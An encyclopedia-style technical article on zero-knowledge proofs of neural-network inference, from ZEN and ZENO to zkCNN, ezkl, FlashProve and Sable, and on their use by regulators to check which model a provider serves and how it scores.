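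For ZENacc, the accuracy proof, the reported constraint counts and proving times cover different numbers of images. The count for LeNet-Face-large, 5.6 billion, is for a test set of 100 images. The listed proving time, about four hours, covers the commitment, a single image and the final accuracy check. The owner can divide the images among several machines, but one machine would need almost 17 days for all 100.

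Dividing the work into separate proofs also increases the total number of constraints, because each proof must recompute the commitment to show that it uses the same weights. The figure of 5.6 billion includes the commitment only once, as if one proof covered every image. For LeNet-Face-large, 100 separate proofs would contain about 16 billion constraints.

### ZENO and knit encoding

ZENO, the 2024 follow-up to ZEN, further reduces the number of constraints when either the weights or the inputs are public. The public values can then be constants in the circuit, so checking the result of a whole dot product takes only one constraint.

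With knit encoding, Feng and colleagues check several of these dot products in one constraint. Suppose a layer has two rows of public weights, (3, 5) and (1, 6), and a secret input (7, 2). The two outputs are 31 and 19. With δ = 1,000, the packed weights are 1,003 and 6,005, and 1,003·7 + 6,005·2 = 19,031. The circuit checks that this equals 31 + 19·1,000. Only the weights are packed, so there are no mixed terms and the slots can be next to each other. Nine dot products of 1,024 entries fit into one field element.

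ZEN could have used the same layout for secret weights. All outputs of a fully connected layer use the same input, so packing only the weights would produce no mixed terms either. Each position would still need a constraint and the sum a bit decomposition, but the circuit could compute nine dot products of 1,024 entries with as many constraints as ZEN uses for four.

Knit encoding has no extraction step, so it needs bounds on the outputs. In the example, a prover could claim outputs of 1,031 and 18, since 1,031 + 18·1,000 is also 19,031. A range check on each output would prevent this. Feng and colleagues say the encoding is secure as long as the weights and inputs cannot overflow a slot, but they do not mention a check against false outputs.

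When the weights are public, a user can run the network and make the proof on their own computer, so nobody else sees the input. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the user of a door lock that recognizes faces proves that the network accepts their photograph without sending the photograph to the lock's manufacturer. ZENinfer cannot do this because the owner of the secret weights has to see the input.

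The opposite case, with secret weights and public images, is harder. Only the first layer has a public input, and its outputs must stay secret because they depend on the secret weights. The next layer therefore multiplies secret values by secret weights, and knit encoding no longer applies. Feng and colleagues still report similar results for this case. That is hard to explain unless their circuits make the intermediate values public, which could let an observer with enough images work out the first layer's weights.

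ZENO also speeds up the construction of linear combinations. Standard software builds a dot product from a chain of two-number additions and copies all earlier terms each time it substitutes one sum into the next, so the work grows with the square of the vector's length. ZENO adds all the terms in one step, which makes the work grow only in proportion to the length. It also divides the work within each layer among processor cores. Neither change alters the constraints. With public weights, these changes and the caching of frequently used results made this stage of proving 68 times faster on average.

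With public weights and a private image, ZENO took 48 seconds to prove a prediction by VGG16, a 16-layer version of VGG. The unoptimized Arkworks library, on which both ZEN and ZENO build, took 398 seconds. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, ZENO cut the time from 5,440 seconds to 680. When both weights and images were private, as in ZENinfer, ZENO was at most 2.01 times faster than the library.

These networks are smaller than one would expect from their names. The VGG16 that Feng and colleagues tested performs about 20 million operations, less than a sixth as many as ZEN's LeNet-Face-large. The LeNet that took ZEN seven minutes took ZENO 15 seconds, but on a different server, with public weights and no mention of a commitment. Feng and colleagues say in the instructions for the code that a laptop is enough for LeNet but that ResNet-50 may need 256 GB of memory. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025)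 still regard the prover's workload as an obstacle to using such proofs for convolutional networks, and propose VerfCNN to reduce that workload while keeping the weights secret.

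## Later proof systems and their use in AI governance

ZEN and ZENO write a network as a general list of constraints and then shorten the list. Later designers gained more efficiency by changing the proof system itself, and by 2026 some of them could prove the outputs of large language models.

### zkCNN and the sumcheck protocol

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) replaced the general circuit with a protocol made for convolutional networks. The new protocol builds on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum, such as any dot product in the network, without adding up the terms.

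For example, the numbers 1, 4, 2 and 6 have the total 13. They are also the values of f(x, y) = 1 + x + 3y + xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover can convince the verifier of the total in two rounds:

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3t, the total over y when x = t | 5 + 8 = 13 | x = 10, which gives 35 |
| 2 | 11 + 13t, the value of f(10, t) | 11 + 24 = 35 | y = 7, which gives 102 |
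| End | nothing | f(10, 7) = 102 | |

A prover who claims a total of 14 must send a line in round 1 that differs from the correct one. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random x almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, which the last check exposes. A list of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds, and each round halves the prover's remaining work (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). When f depends on secret weights, the prover supplies the final value of f by opening a commitment at the chosen point.

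zkCNN adds a version of sumcheck for the fast Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication. The time needed to prove the convolution grows only in proportion to its size, more slowly than the time needed to compute it. For a VGG16 network with 15 million parameters, proving took 88.3 seconds and checking took 59.3 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues also proved the network's accuracy on 20 images.

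In one reported comparison, zkCNN was 213 times faster than ZEN on LeNet-5. ZEN's own timings make this gap plausible. Its largest network, which has roughly 7 million weights judging by the size of its commitment, took about four hours. That is more than 160 times as long as zkCNN needed for a network with twice as many weights.

ZEN criticizes zkCNN for being interactive. The verifier has to be online to send random numbers, and a third party who reads the exchange later can't tell whether the two sides colluded. This is a fair criticism of zkCNN as first presented. But because the verifier contributes only random numbers, the prover can instead compute them from a hash of the messages so far. This standard method, called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, is used in most later sumcheck systems. ZEN's proofs are still much smaller, at 192 bytes compared with 341 kilobytes for zkCNN. The difference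 matters on a blockchain, where storage is expensive, but hardly matters to a regulator.

Liu and Zhang later helped build DeepProve, which Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (*DeepProve*, 2026) present as a system for proving complete language-model inference. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3.

### ezkl

ezkl takes the general approach further than ZEN and accepts many more kinds of network. The user exports a trained model to ONNX, a file format that PyTorch and other libraries share, and marks the weights, inputs and outputs as public, private or hashed. A hash of the weights does the work of ZEN's commitment. ezkl then uses sample data to choose a fixed-point format for the numbers, builds a halo2 circuit with lookup tables for the nonlinear functions, and produces the proving and verification keys.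 Unlike in ZEN, one public setup serves all circuits up to a certain size.

This generality produces the redundant constraints that Xue and colleagues measured, but missing constraints would be worse. In ezkl's *Security*, an undated documentation page, the developers warn that nobody has audited the software and that a circuit with too few constraints can let a false statement pass.

ZKTorch, which Chen, Tang and Kang published in 2025, compiles a model into basic operations, uses a specialized proof for each kind of operation, and merges these proofs.

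### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, in November 2026. Researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and other institutions tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts. In each expert layer, a router sends every token to one of 128 subnetworks, so only about 17 billion parameters are active for any token. FlashProve's workload depends on this smaller number. Its proofs also cover the router's choice without revealing it.

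Like ZEN, FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, in this case built from 4-bit weights that a third party had released. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, describes the construction. FlashProve works in a 64-bit field, where multiplication takes much less computation than in ZEN's 254-bit field. The provider encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats data as a polynomial and records its value at extra points. Two different polynomials differ at most of these points, so a few random samples are enough to detect a change. A tree of hashes then reduces the encoded weights to a short commitment.

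This preparation takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The limit arises because the hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

After the model has replied to a customer, separate hardware repeats the computation in integers, records the steps and makes the proof. On one H100, a data-center graphics chip, a single proof takes 58 seconds and a batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, according to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese report on the technical paper. Batching takes less time per proof because the requests share the work of checking the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, though on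 different hardware, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in each request's 1,024-token window, including the prompt. By default, a proof checks only the first output token after the prompt and shows that the model gave it the highest score. At 24 proofs per 223 seconds, FlashProve checks about one token every nine seconds this way. It can also check every token of a stored reply in about the same time, or 39 reply tokens per second, but Solberg notes that this test is looser than requiring each token to have the highest score. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words, and a reply that has been cut short still passes.

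Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same requests, and 94 times at the highest load in the tests. Customers get the proof after the reply, so they may act on a tampered answer before they can detect the tampering. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

FlashProve's designers took more care than ZEN's over gaps like ZEN's missing range checks. They proved the protocol sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean alongside the fast one in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic still does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

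Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

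### Matching the deployed model to the evaluated one

A regulator may want to know that a company is serving the model that outside evaluators tested, and inference proofs are best suited to showing this. The evaluator records the tested model's commitment, and anyone who later receives a proof compares its commitment with the recorded one. A fine-tuned or cheaper model has different weights, so it has a different commitment.

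*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes this use as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The same proofs can reveal tampering by insiders, which gives developers their own reason to want them. A regulator could also publish a list of approved commitments and ask providers to prove that their replies came from models on the list.

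Proving every reply would take far too much computation, but random checks would be enough. FlashProve could prove the 366 replies that Kang and colleagues require for a 1% bound in about an hour on one H100, if the replies fit into its window. The sample has to come from all of the provider's traffic, since proofs for one customer don't show what others received. The regulator would therefore need a complete log that the provider cannot edit.

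A harder problem is that the integer model in the proof is usually not the one that customers use. Providers run models in floating point, and small rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original differ on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure is 13.7%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent proposal despite its name, points out that an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine reply. Random checks are much less effective if a dishonest provider can blame a missing proof on rounding.

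Solberg proposes that the provider serve the integer model itself. Evaluators would then have to test that version too, because results for the floating-point model might not apply to it. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but neither test measures dangerous capabilities or refusals.

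A model with the same weights can also behave differently under different instructions, and an evaluator may test it with one hidden prompt while customers use it with another. FlashProve's verifier needs the full input, so a provider would have to disclose the hidden prompt to prove a reply. Song's design includes hidden prompts and the sampling rule in the commitment.

### Scores of hidden models

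ZENacc was designed to prove that a hidden model reached a stated score, and faster systems now make such proofs practical for much larger models. An auditor might write 600 multiple-choice questions, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. If each question fits into 1,024 tokens and needs a one-token answer, FlashProve could prove all the answers in 25 batches, taking about an hour and a half on one H100, compared with almost 17 days for 100 images on ZEN's largest network. However, the auditor would see each answer, whereas ZENacc reveals only the total.

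*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving that a committed language model reaches a claimed value on inputs that an auditor chooses. It can use the same circuit to audit fairness and safety. Xia and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 512-token audit of a 13-billion-parameter model. That time covers only part of the model's operations, and the benchmark used synthetic inputs, so the result is evidence about speed and not about any real model's safety.

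The limits of ZENacc's scores apply here too. An auditor can write the questions after the developer commits to a model. The auditor can also require the developer to register every model it commits to, so that it cannot quietly discard models that score badly.

Safety tests pose a difficulty that ordinary accuracy tests don't, because the developer may want a low score. Anthropic suggests that a company could prove that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of code and found none. FlashProve would need about seven hours to prove a million reply tokens. The proof would show that the model made the attempt, but it would be equally valid if the prompt were badly written. The auditor therefore has to choose the prompts, and may also need to fine-tune the model to find out what it can do with more help.

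### Limits on training and deployment

Inference proofs are weakest at showing that something did not happen. A company can prove that it generated at least a certain number of tokens, or that certain replies came from an approved model, but not that it generated nothing else, because it could run a secret model without producing proofs.

Anthropic nevertheless proposes a use in what it calls AI pacing, rules that slow the development of more powerful models. Under some proposals, companies would have to use certain chips to serve existing models rather than train stronger ones. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists confirming that hardware is serving inference among the suggested uses. A regulator could ask companies to prove that they ran enough inference to account for the chips' time.

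As 孙 points out, such proofs cannot rule out that training is also taking place. They also do not identify the chips that did the work. Song says the proofs in *FlashProve-Next* are about possession of a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what", and the same is true of FlashProve. The regulator would also need a register of chips, a reliable estimate of how much inference they can do, and inspections or monitoring devices to confirm where the work took place.

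Proofs of training can show that each update to a model followed a declared procedure on committed data. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters added to a model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a 100-day training run would take more than 270 years on the same hardware.

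*zkLLMPoT* proves only the finished model's performance, so its workload does not depend on the number of training steps. Because it does not verify those steps, it could not enforce a limit on training computation. Even a proof of every step would cover only the run that the developer declared. A treaty partner worried about secret training would learn more from inspections, records of chip sales and electricity use, and protected whistleblowers.

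### Cheaper checks

Trusted hardware is the main alternative to proofs. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement about the software and model it has loaded, which adds little overhead. The signature can also tie a computation to a particular chip, which a proof of inference cannot do. Song objects that this requires trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware instead, and that the method he examines works only on certain GPUs and not on Google's or Amazon's AI chips. The objection about trust is stronger between rival states, because the inspected state physically controls the chips and the other state may distrust the manufacturer.

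Xia and colleagues prefer proofs because anyone can check them without trusting hardware. The proofs can be trusted only as long as their cryptographic assumptions hold. These include the security of elliptic curves for ZEN and of hash functions for FlashProve.

Sampled checks keep the cryptographic commitment but examine only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. For ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. One check gives much weaker assurance than a full proof, but a regulator can repeat it. If each check had a 10% chance of exposing a dishonest provider, the provider would escape detection in 50 independent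 checks only about 0.5% of the time. That may be enough to deter a company that faces a large fine, but it would not reassure someone who depends on a single answer.

Song samples the floating-point computation that the provider actually runs, with an allowance for rounding, so it doesn't need an integer version of that computation. But at the default settings, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the work of proving about 6.6-fold.

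*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes verifying inference with methods for computing with private data. For a single pass through Llama-2-7B, one version was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method, but it provides weaker guarantees.

An inspector with access to the weights can use simpler methods than zero-knowledge proofs. For example, the provider can record a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the inspector can rerun the request and compare fingerprints. Song rules this out for ordinary customers of closed models because they have neither the weights nor the hidden prompts. A regulator with legal powers could demand both, or could test the model on the company's premises, and would then need zero-knowledge proofs mainly to convince people outside the inspection.
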